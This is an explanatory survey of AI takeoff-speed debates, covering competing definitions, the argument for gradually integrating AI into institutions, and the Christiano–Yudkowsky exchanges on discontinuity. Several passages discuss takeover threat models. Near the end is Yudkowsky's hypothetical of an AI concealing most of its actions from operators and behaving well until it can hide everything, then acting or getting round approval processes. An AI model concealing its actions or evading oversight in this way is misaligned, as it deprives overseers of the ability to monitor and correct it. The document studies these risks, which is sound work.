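# Slow and fast AI takeoff, and the case for gradual integration of AI into human institutions

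## What an AI takeoff is, and the argument for gradual integration

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to being able to transform it. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described the resulting influence as "overwhelming". In a gradual takeoff, weaker AI changes the world a great deal before the most powerful AI exists. In a fast takeoff, very powerful AI arrives before weaker AI has had such effects.

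In a gradual takeoff, hospital managers, judges and ministers would already have years of experience with AI nearly as strong by the time the most powerful systems appeared. They would also have rules for using it that they had already corrected once or twice. In a fast takeoff, they would have little of either.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In this version, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. The compression matters because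 human thought and the fixed schedules of many institutions do not speed up along with technology. If everything sped up equally, history would run the same course faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine the century at its normal length, with the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that other disputes about AI also depend on takeoff speed. The first country to build very powerful AI could probably impose its will on the rest if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons. Slowing AI down looks attractive if it gives society a year or two to absorb 2100-level technology before 2200-level technology arrives. Someone who expects AI to speed up science only modestly will think both concerns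 are overblown.

### Four terms, and a hospital

A capability is something an AI system can do to a given standard, such as turning a doctor's dictated notes into accurate text. Superintelligence is AI that does nearly everything better than the best humans. Chess programs already outperform grandmasters at one game, and a superintelligence would also outperform the best diagnosticians, lawyers, engineers and AI researchers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. A milder and more common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

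An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules, roles and procedures. A hospital, for example, has prescribing rules and a complaints procedure that remain as staff come and go. Integration means giving AI a defined place in an institution's work, with rules on what it may do and who is responsible for it. A hospital integrates AI when it lets doctors ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, on the understanding that the doctor makes the decision and is liable for it. If a doctor consults the same chatbot privately, the doctor is using AI but the hospital has not integrated it.

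Surveys tend to group different uses of AI together. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, a figure that includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all limit what a doctor can hand over to AI, and these existing checks are much of the reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge.

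### Three clocks

It helps to distinguish how fast AI improves, how fast organisations adopt it, and how fast rules change, because people arguing about takeoff often treat these as one question.

The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its impact on the world grows. Narayanan and Kapoor make a finer distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through organisations, together with the changes in work that make it useful. In the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of invention, a code editor built on them as an example of innovation, and people starting to make simple apps for themselves as an early sign of diffusion.

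AI capabilities and their adoption can advance at very different rates. Mint's November 2026 opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* contrasted OpenAI's release of solutions to 377 previously unresolved mathematics questions with the chatbot at the columnist's own bank, which still could not sort out a funds transfer. Even when a capability is available, few people may use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide reports that almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

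Requirements for independent audits of AI companies are taking shape only slowly, through state laws, agreements with the White House and bargaining in Congress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Until these requirements exist, outside evaluators such as METR need each company's permission to inspect it.

The three affect one another. Wider use brings in money that pays for better AI. Strict rules can delay adoption in a hospital without affecting a laboratory's research. The gap between improvement and adoption nearly closes at AI companies, which can use a new model to help develop its successor without waiting for outside customers. Much of the argument for a fast takeoff starts from this ability.

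### What "slow" means

Gradual takeoff has an older and more common name, "slow takeoff", which is misleading because the change it describes need not be slow. Its best-known advocate is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he defined slow takeoff by how quickly the world economy doubles, then explained that the real disagreement is about what happens before powerful AGI exists. He expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then, so that AGI would arrive "in a world where everything is already going crazy". He understood his opponents to be picturing a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. In Christiano's usage, then, a slow takeoff is one in which AI has a larger effect earlier.

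A slow takeoff in this sense could well take less calendar time than a fast one, though many readers assumed it would take more. The LessWrong writer Raemon admits to having long made that assumption in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. If progress is smooth, AI helps to build better AI throughout, whereas if progress is abrupt, developers may make no serious use of AI in their own research until near the end. Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* by comparing a slow takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but which you still would not want to ski down. Raemon would rather say "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

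In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risk within six to twelve months. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control and people could no longer stop them. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless developers slow down.

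Narayanan and Kapoor are a different kind of gradualist. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, with people and organisations keeping control throughout. Cotra would probably not call this a slow takeoff, because even in the slow version in her essay, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated. The optimistic argument that follows draws on both kinds of gradualism and assumes more than Christiano predicted.

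### The case for gradual integration

Nobody in this debate has set the case out as a numbered argument. What follows is a reconstruction, put together mainly from Christiano's early posts and from Narayanan and Kapoor's essays:

1. Very powerful AI comes after AI that is only somewhat weaker.
2. The interval between them is long by institutional standards.
3. During that interval, organisations widely adopt the weaker AI.
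4. Adoption places AI under rules, roles and checks, and institutions learn from using it.
5. Drastic change therefore comes to a world that is able to manage it.

Premise 1 and part of premise 3 come from Christiano, who summarized his basic case in two claims: "it's easier to build a crappier version of something", and "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact". An inferior version therefore comes first, and people have good reason to use it because it is nearly as useful. Christiano thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

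The interval in premise 2 has to be long relative to how fast institutions adapt. A hospital needs time to buy a system, train its staff, discover where the system fails and rewrite its procedures. A legislature needs time to pass a law and then see how courts interpret it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be enough time because they think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI, where improving its design can't remove them. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with their opponents, they add that laboratory work alone won't produce AGI in the strong sense, which would require a feedback loop with the real world that limits the pace of development. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a year during takeoff is more valuable than a year before it.

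Premises 2 and 3 constrain each other. If hospitals need fifteen years to absorb a new kind of AI, a five-year interval is too short, however smoothly capabilities rise. Narayanan and Kapoor count slow diffusion as a protection, because AI's harms, like its benefits, come when people deploy a system rather than when a laboratory develops it. But in the argument above, slow diffusion also delays the experience that institutions are supposed to learn from.

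The guide supports premise 4 by noting that individuals, firms and regulators can intervene at many points in the long chain of causes between a new capability and its effect on society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. They also describe OpenAI engineers who work directly with the manufacturer John Deere and with farmers on personalised recommendations for pesticide use. This arrangement gives both supplier and user a chance to find errors before much depends on the recommendations.

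Although premise 5 reads like a conclusion, it adds the assumption that lessons learned on weaker AI still hold for stronger AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim modestly. They don't try to describe what lies beyond the advanced but still controllable AI in their essay, and compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution trying to predict electricity. If the world they do describe arrives, they write, people will be better placed to prepare for whatever follows it.

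### The case for a fast takeoff

The opposing case runs through the same five steps:

1. The AI that precedes very powerful AI is far less useful, or exists only briefly.
2. The interval is short by institutional standards, perhaps a matter of months.
3. Most organisations have no time to adopt the strongest systems, which work mainly inside the companies that build them.
4. Institutions learn from weak tools, and the checks that were adequate for those tools fail with their successors.
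5. Drastic change comes to a world much like today's, which is not ready for it.

Few people hold all five, and it matters which premise they deny first. Some reject premise 1 of the gradual case because they expect a discontinuity, meaning a jump in capability far larger than the earlier trend would suggest. Their favourite analogy is the chimpanzee, which is biologically close to humans but has had far less effect on the planet. If the last system before AGI falls short in the same way, nobody will find much use for it, and institutions will have nothing relevant to practise on.

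Another version does not dispute premise 1 but denies premise 2. Its mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. If each round of progress comes sooner than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, takes this position. In the joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems. The team also expects continuous progress, but thinks it will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, leaving little time to respond. They also deny premise 4 for the strongest systems. They think outside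 controls will be enough for weaker AI but will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, unless developers have by then solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations.

Premise 3 can fail along with premise 2. In Cotra's sketch of a fast takeoff, physical technology hardly changes during the software explosion, so a hospital or a ministry would notice little unusual. Centuries' worth of inventions would then follow within months, weeks or even days.

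*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the *AI 2027* team, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, which would leave a ministry that budgets annually only one budget in which to plan for it.

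Estimates on the other side are lower. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Premise 2 could also fail without an intelligence explosion. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that steady progress at the present rate will make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years, and that people living through it might not be able to tell it from an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that capabilities alone determine little about AI's power, because most of the limits on that power lie outside the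 AI. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

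## How takeoff speed is defined and measured

Two forecasts of takeoff speed contradict each other only if they measure the same thing. The three best-known definitions measure different things, so the same course of events can be fast by one definition and slow by another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Christiano looks at how abruptly growth in world output accelerates. Tom Davidson, who wrote on the subject while a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the time from when AI can do a fifth of all mental work to when it can do all of it.

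### Duration, output and tasks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes, hours or days. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the rival meanings, he measures from the point when a machine is roughly as intelligent as a human to the point when machine intelligence vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. The categories differ in how much anyone could do in response. Over decades, governments could react, and developers could test each slightly stronger system before building the next. Over days, the outcome would depend on what happened inside the leading project. *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of a reading group on the book, records that Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely without ruling out a slow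 one, though the group's organiser did not think his argument held.

Bostrom's measure starts at human-level AI, so it leaves out the earlier period that the case for gradual integration relies on. Christiano's 2018 definition includes that period. Under his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling must come before the first two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The world economy now grows by roughly 3 percent a year. Christiano expected very powerful AI to raise growth to perhaps 50 percent a year, some years before stronger AI raised it to 100 percent.

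He classed every other growth path as fast. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that this overlooks a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year. A takeoff can also be slow by this test yet give institutions little more than four years of visibly abnormal growth.

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines takeoff speed as the time from AI that could "readily automate" 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if organisations would profit from adapting their software and working methods to it, they could finish adapting within a year if they made it a priority, and there is enough computing power to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who now does the task. The percentage can therefore rise before any organisation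 has handed over the work.

Davidson admits that starting at 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough to reach a 5 percent threshold, and by 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world. He estimates that AI at 20 percent could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, about half of which pays for labour.

Davidson estimated the interval by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, developers need to train an AI that can do every task than to train one that can do a fifth of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. With human investment alone, crossing that distance takes about eight years. Once he allowed for AI's help with research and for uncertainty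 in the inputs, the median fell to about three years. One simulation in ten finished within ten months, and one in ten took more than twelve years. His personal estimate had the same median and a wider spread.

Davidson's measure of takeoff ends at roughly the point where Bostrom's begins. Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff. Whether the same events would count as slow by Christiano's test depends on how much firms had used AI in the years before.

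Speed is also easy to confuse with concentration. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* recounts a long debate in which the economist Robin Hanson argued against a "hard takeoff" with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the economy double every few months, but "hard takeoff" in that debate meant a single AI project outrunning the rest of the world, and he expected many projects to advance together.

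Cotra prefers to measure takeoff in years of technological progress. Her baseline is the average pace at which people have improved batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past twenty years. The speed of takeoff is how many years of progress at that pace happen in one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. She likes this measure partly because it avoids the vague terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". Tobias Baumann also avoids them, proposing to track how quickly autonomous AI's share of world economic activity rises. He expects AI to overtake people in some abilities well before others, so that no single moment counts as reaching human level.

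### How a small change flips the label

Christiano's test gives a definite answer, but a small difference in growth can change it. He has a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output *H* plus AI output *a*.

Suppose that AI output, *a*, triples every year while human output, *H*, stays constant. Total output first doubles within a year when *H* + 3*a* = 2(*H* + *a*), which gives *a* = *H*. Total output is then 2*H*, and a year later it is 4*H*. Four years before the one-year doubling began, AI output was only *H*/81 and total output was about 1.01*H*, so total output grew 1.98-fold over those four years, just short of doubling. But human output does grow, and growth of less than half a percent a year is enough to complete the four-year doubling, so this takeoff is slow.

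Now suppose that *a* grows tenfold every year. Solving *H* + 10*a* = 2(*H* + *a*) gives *a* = *H*/8, so total output goes from 1.125*H* to 2.25*H* within the year. Four years earlier, AI output was *H*/80,000. AI has therefore raised output by only an eighth before the one-year doubling begins, and ordinary human growth is far too slow to make up the rest of a four-year doubling, so this takeoff is fast.

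The boundary lies much closer to three than to ten. The table repeats the calculation with human output growing by 3 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the four years before | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 194% of human output | 3.13-fold | slow |
| 3-fold | 97% of human output | 2.19-fold | slow |
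| 3.5-fold | 65% of human output | 1.84-fold | fast |
| 10-fold | 12% of human output | 1.26-fold | fast |

Takeoff counts as fast rather than slow when AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. Output that doubles every seven and a half months is therefore a slow takeoff and output that doubles every six and a half months is a fast one, though a government ministry would have much the same experience in both cases.

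In 2018, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance. He later raised this to between 40 and 50 percent, but nearly all of that probability was for growth not far past the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. He put the chance of a sudden leap to overwhelming power below 10 percent.

In reality AI and people are not perfect substitutes. For example, an AI might handle short tasks but need people for long ones. When each makes the other more productive, total output is greater than *H* + *a*, and growth picks up while AI alone is still weak. Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance that this effect alone would make the takeoff clearly slow, but he also thought the effect could plausibly be small, because full automation has large advantages of its own.

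He thought the biggest unknown was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If it earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff was very likely. If it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow or fast would depend heavily on how much people valued speculative investments in AI.

### Whether output is the right thing to measure

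World output is a sum of very different things, and the total depends on the basket of goods that statisticians use. Suppose a basket costs $100, half of it spent on things AI can make and half on things it can't. The basket would cost $55 if AI made its half ten times cheaper, and just over $50 if AI made its half ten thousand times cheaper. The measured gain is nearly the same, although AI is a thousand times more productive in the second case. Christiano accepts that takeoff may well be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, mainly because there are different ways to value AI research against other mental work.

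He chose output as the measure because he expected growth to speed up alongside the other consequences of very powerful AI, including large military advantages.

Kokotajlo thinks economic growth may speed up too late to be a useful measure of takeoff. He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Certain AI capabilities would cause that loss after some delay, and perhaps quite different capabilities would speed up the economy after their own delay. Anyone who measures takeoff by growth needs a reason to think that the point of no return and the economic speedup will coincide.

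He describes several scenarios in which they don't. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction long before AI was cheap enough to replace millions of workers. Taking power can also be faster than accelerating the world economy, which requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market, or AI built for persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do.

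Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but growth in world output did not accelerate sharply until around 1850. Christiano answered with population figures. The United Kingdom's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already very fast by historical standards, and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. On those figures, the acceleration was under way well before the conquests were complete. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought, but he maintained his argument. Christiano still expected growth to come first, because firms could develop and deploy AI products so quickly that they would speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed.

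The two measures can give different results. Kokotajlo imagines an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought and is clever enough to neutralise anyone who might oppose it. People lose control early, but the AGI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's test, that is a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone. Unless what the AI builds afterwards counts as output, there is then no one-year doubling, and therefore no takeoff by Christiano's test.

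Instead of growth, Kokotajlo would look at five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- Smaller AI failures have given people something to learn from.
- The most important AI systems differ from one another, instead of being copies of one model.
- Many people are worried about the risk.
- Several projects are near the front.
- The world is already changing in strange and important ways.

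The more conditions on Kokotajlo's list hold, the slower the takeoff. He admits that the list has no precise criteria, and two people could easily score it differently. But it suits the case for gradual integration better than economic output does, because institutions can learn from weaker AI only if it fails in visible ways and somebody is paying attention, and growth of 19 percent a year doesn't guarantee either.

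### Precedents for a fast takeoff

Kokotajlo also studied whether a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be unprecedented. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searches estimates of world output reaching back to prehistory for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling over a period at most four times as long.

The search found two cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, output doubled in 6,000 years, and it had probably not doubled in the 24,000 years before that. Records from this early are sparse, but at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, output would have taken around 45,000 years to double.

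The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, because slower doublings led up to it. The centuries after 1300 come close to a fast takeoff. Output doubled over the next 300 years but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. However, it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so a slower doubling did come first. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

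A fast takeoff would therefore have a precedent, but the evidence for it is weak. The two cases follow directly on each other and may be parts of a single long acceleration. They also rest on estimates for dates a thousand years or more apart. Neither exceeds the threshold by much. To count, the earlier doubling must take more than four times as long as the later one, and it took six times as long in one case and about seven and a half times as long in the other.

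Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) puts Christiano's test to users of the forecasting site. In spring 2025, the combined forecast of the 221 people who had answered was a 57 percent chance that the four-year doubling would come first.

### Late 2026 by each definition

By late 2026 AI had solved famous mathematical problems, while measured productivity gains were still small. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent much more reasonable.

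By Christiano's test, which is based on how fast economic output doubles, takeoff has not begun. If Moll and Imas are right, output will take 14 to 18 years to double, so the test would not count this period as a takeoff, regardless of AI's progress in mathematics.

Even much more drastic change could happen without output doubling in four years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. At that rate output takes five years to double, yet AI would be far beyond the 20 percent of cognitive tasks at which Davidson starts measuring takeoff.

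It is hard to tell whether AI has already passed Davidson's 20 percent mark. In 2023 he estimated, from the approximate size of the AI market, that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, and he warned that the share would be hard to measure in practice. Productivity figures reflect what organisations have already done with AI, while his definition allows them a year of determined effort to adapt, so the share could be high despite weak productivity figures. AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems don't show that the share is high, because research mathematicians do only a tiny part of the world's paid mental work.

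Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI is roughly human-level. That point is hard to date when one AI can settle the Navier–Stokes problem while a bank's chatbot can't sort out a transfer. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) cites the *AI 2027* team's median forecast of July 2027 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The post's own model gives February 2029, because it assumes that AI will be slower to learn which research results have real value. AI could meet Bostrom's looser standard sooner. If superintelligence then followed within a year, as Davidson guessed, the takeoff would be moderate.

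Forecasts this short also largely settle Christiano's test in advance. A four-year doubling that began at the end of 2026 would not finish until the end of 2030. If superintelligence arrives before then and doubles output within a year, the takeoff is fast, even if people already use weaker AI widely. The scenario Christiano now warns about would probably be a fast takeoff by his own definition.

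The evidence is more mixed by Kokotajlo's list. Two of his signs of a slow takeoff are present: Anthropic and OpenAI are both near the front, and alarm about AI has spread well beyond the few researchers who worried about it in 2018. Neither sign depends on how many years remain.

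## Whether very powerful AI would arrive abruptly

Premise 1 of the case for gradual integration is that very powerful AI will come after AI that is only somewhat weaker. This could be true even if superintelligence arrives within a few years. Christiano is the premise's best-known defender and Yudkowsky its best-known critic. Much of their disagreement is about how to interpret past cases, including the evolution of humans, the first nuclear reactor and computer Go.

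### Why a slightly worse version should come first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that many AI developers are trying to make AI as useful as they can, so they will pursue any ability that adds a lot of usefulness as early as possible, even if the resulting system is slow or expensive. He also claims that a worse version is easier to build. He therefore expects a weaker AI, nearly as valuable in both war and the economy, to come before the strongest one.

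Investors have a reason to fund weaker but profitable AI before anyone can build an overwhelmingly powerful system. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much, train an AGI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. A rival could also have spent less, sooner, on a smaller military advantage and used it to seize the company's assets. An abrupt jump to overwhelming power would require everybody to have passed up these opportunities.

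When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay online, Christiano added that big leaps are most likely where people have spent little, because researchers in a well-funded field have already made the easy improvements. He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected this to reach trillions before AI became transformative. He said he would expect something closer to Yudkowsky's picture if spending leapt from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, or if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then changed their minds.

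### One project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated hard takeoff in a series of blog posts in late 2008, before Christiano's essay. Hanson expected many projects to advance together because he thought an intelligent system needs a huge stock of knowledge and specialised tools, and no single team can produce most of it. He thought firms would copy and buy what others had made, which would keep the leader's advantage small. Yudkowsky thought one project might discover a general method for building minds. Its AI could then produce knowledge and tools for itself, and a modest lead could become an overwhelming one.

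Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains running on computers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Christiano's argument for gradual progress doesn't depend on brain copying.

The engineer Eric Drexler's picture of AI is closer to Hanson's. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services, such as translation, circuit design and programming. Some of these services help to develop new ones. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligence could, without any single system doing everything or pursuing goals of its own.

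Later events partly contradicted both sides. A large language model is a single general system, unlike the specialised tools Hanson expected or the services Drexler described. Yudkowsky counts the generality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence against Hanson. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both remained among the leading developers, so no single project has yet gained the large lead that Yudkowsky feared.

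### Chimpanzees and the last gear

Yudkowsky accepts that every technology has precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. General intelligence might need a final ingredient, like a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added" (from the 2008 debate, quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*).

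His main example is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The human brain shares most of its design with the chimpanzee's, yet the skills that helped early humans chip handaxes and outwit one another were general enough for physics and engineering.

Christiano replies that natural selection was not favouring usefulness. A species can improve steadily at surviving and reproducing while its other abilities change abruptly, because selection is not acting on them directly. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so he expects it to rise steadily. Yudkowsky answers that this difference in aim does not matter, because adding fairly few genes to an ape was enough to produce a far more general mind. He concludes that small changes in design can have that effect, and that AI developers might find such a change too.

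They also disagreed about what the change was. In the later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that it was mainly bigger brains with more neurons. Brains had been growing increasingly fast among both primates and birds, so the acceleration began long before humans and chimpanzees separated. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. If size were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because extra brain tissue would have added relatively little to the energy they needed. Cotra and Christiano replied that elephant brains have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons, and Christiano added that much of an elephant's brain controls its large body. Yudkowsky conceded that intelligence would be less frightening if it came from simply adding more of the same.

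*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the human leap to culture. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, but humans began to pass on what they learned, so each generation could build on the discoveries of all earlier ones. AI developers have no similar gain available. Each leading model already uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If it uses three times as much, all its predecessors combined used only half as much as it does, so reusing all their work would add comparatively little.

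The chimpanzee comparison shows that a jump in general ability is possible, but it is a single case with at least three competing explanations. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, calls its own arguments quite speculative and reports only a slight shift toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Chain reactions and aeroplanes

Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a threshold like the one in his second analogy, the nuclear chain reaction. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Over 10,000 rounds, a thousand splits die out almost completely if the factor is 0.999, but grow to about 22 million if it is 1.001. An hour before the uranium pile built by physicists at the University of Chicago became critical, meaning that its factor reached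 1, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power.

Christiano responded by asking how long an AI would need to improve itself explosively without human help, and suggested that this time might halve every year. At that rate, an AI that needs two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would finish long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first, but did not think it was clear that it would come more than two years earlier. Cotra summarized the disagreement by saying that today's AI would need infinite time, which Yudkowsky expects to fall straight to something very short, whereas Christiano expects it to fall to something long and then keep shrinking. Who is right depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next.

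Christiano finds the atomic bomb the hardest example of abrupt technological change to dismiss. He regards it as the outer limit of what is plausible for AI, but expects AI to be more like computers, cars, trains and solar panels. Even the bomb took years and tens of billions of today's dollars to build, and the United States, which built it, accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions.

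Yudkowsky thinks the Wright brothers' aeroplane illustrates the same point as the bomb. Their earlier prototypes were gliders, not powered aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. Christiano answers that the first aeroplane was nearly useless and had to improve a lot before it mattered, by which time aviation was an industry with many competitors. The two also discussed whether inventors like the Wrights knew something others didn't. Yudkowsky took Christiano to believe that such secrets can exist only where the field is tiny and the invention has little immediate value.

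Computer Go was a small field of this kind. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so the field had made 16 years of progress at that rate in about five years. After discussing the figures with colleagues, Christiano raised his estimate of DeepMind's lead over the trend from five years to ten. He attributes the leap to a large company entering a field where individual programmers had done most of the work. Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI to come from a similarly neglected field, even if companies are spending trillions on AI in general.

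He also argues that smooth progress in ability can have abrupt effects. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to behave well until it could hide everything, and then to act. Regulation produces a similar jump. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes years, but that changes once an AI is capable enough to get round the approval process.

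This last argument makes Yudkowsky's position hard to test. He expects AI's economic effects to look unremarkable until shortly before the end of the world. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky counted past surprises as evidence for his view without offering predictions that could prove wrong. They ended the 2021 chat without agreeing on a bet.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for technologies that people thought had advanced suddenly. It found 21 and collected data on 38 related trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose a quantity has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100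 years of progress, in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
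| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
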